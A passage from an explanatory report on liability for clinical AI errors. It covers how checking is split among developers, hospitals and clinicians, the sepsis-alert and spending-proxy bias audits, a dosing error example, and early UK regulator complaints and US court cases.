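| Clinician | Whether the data match the patient in the room, and whether the advice suits that patient's condition and wishes | How often the tool is wrong, or whether the developer has changed it |
| Hospital | Which parts of the record reach the tool, how it performs on local patients, and whether staff have time to review its advice | What the developer trained it on, or how it fails elsewhere |
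| Developer | Training data, test results, the effects of each update and error reports from all its customers | Whether a patient's record is accurate, or what the doctor saw on examination |

Some failures are visible only in data from many patients. In the outside evaluation that Sánchez reviews, about 88% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were false alarms. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time and had no good way to judge the overall pattern, but a hospital could have found it by comparing a few hundred alerts with the patients' outcomes.

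Other failures come from a choice the developer made. Sánchez also describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of commercial software that selected patients for extra care. The software used past spending as a measure of illness, although less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor could not have detected this disparity from one patient's score, and the researchers needed the records of 49,618 patients to find it.

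In the apixaban case, all three parties could have prevented the error. The hospital could have made sure that weights in nursing notes reached the model. The developer could have made the software prompt for a weight before it recommended a dose. The doctor could have weighed the woman.

The developer's is probably the cheapest of these. If a two-minute check costs £4 of a clinician's time, as in the earlier example, a hospital would spend £20,000 a year checking 5,000 recommendations. The developer would pay for a software change only once, and it would protect patients in every hospital that used the software. It would also work when the doctor is tired. The doctor would still have to make sure the weight was right, because nobody else is in the room with the patient.

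When several parties share the work of checking, each may leave it to the others. Suppose the developer, the hospital and the clinician each independently catch half of all errors. Only 12.5% of errors then reach patients. If each relaxes because the other two are checking, and catches only 20%, about 51% get through, which is no better than one party working alone and catching half. A rule that makes everyone responsible for "safe use" encourages this. The rule could instead make the developer responsible for flagging missing inputs, the hospital for auditing samples and the clinician for confirming the patient's details, so that someone can later show whether each task was done.

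### Complaints and claims so far

Few cases have tested any of these arrangements. The first NHS claims to name AI as a possible factor are only allegations. NHS Resolution is drafting guidance on liability for AI, according to Pulse. According to Sánchez, Sokol recommends in the opinion article that reported the claims that doctors be able to justify accepting or rejecting a system's advice. Their reasons should go beyond the fact that the system gave the advice, and they should record them.

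Professional regulators have received few complaints about AI. Patient Safety Learning (2026), citing the *Health Service Journal*, reports that the General Medical Council received eight complaints about alleged inappropriate use of AI in 2025, each concerning a different doctor, and six more in the first half of 2026. It closed six of the first eight after an initial assessment and investigated the other two, one of which was still open. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received four referrals in 2025 and one in 2026. These numbers are a poor measure of how often AI contributes to harm, because patients can complain about AI only if they know someone used it.

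In the United States, physicians "bear the biggest risk," according to one expert interviewed by Medical Economics (2025), while hospitals are exposed to liability if they fail to vet and govern their tools properly. There still appears to be no reported court decision on whether a clinician was negligent in acting on a language model's advice.

The closest case Bettelheim describes is a wrongful death claim over an algorithm-driven tool that screened patients for heart abnormalities, which reached Alabama's Supreme Court in 2023. The developer was not liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts accept such clauses, developers could make clinicians responsible for checking by contract, whether or not clinicians are able to do it. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, sees courts moving towards holding companies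 responsible for what their AI systems do.

Developers of regulated devices may also argue that federal authorisation protects them from patients' claims. In *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), a Louisiana court considered whether a manufacturer could use one type of FDA authorisation to block broad injury and product liability claims. The case did not involve AI, but Medical Economics points out that many AI devices reach the market through the same type of authorisation. Developers of exempt software could not easily argue this, because the FDA never authorised their products.
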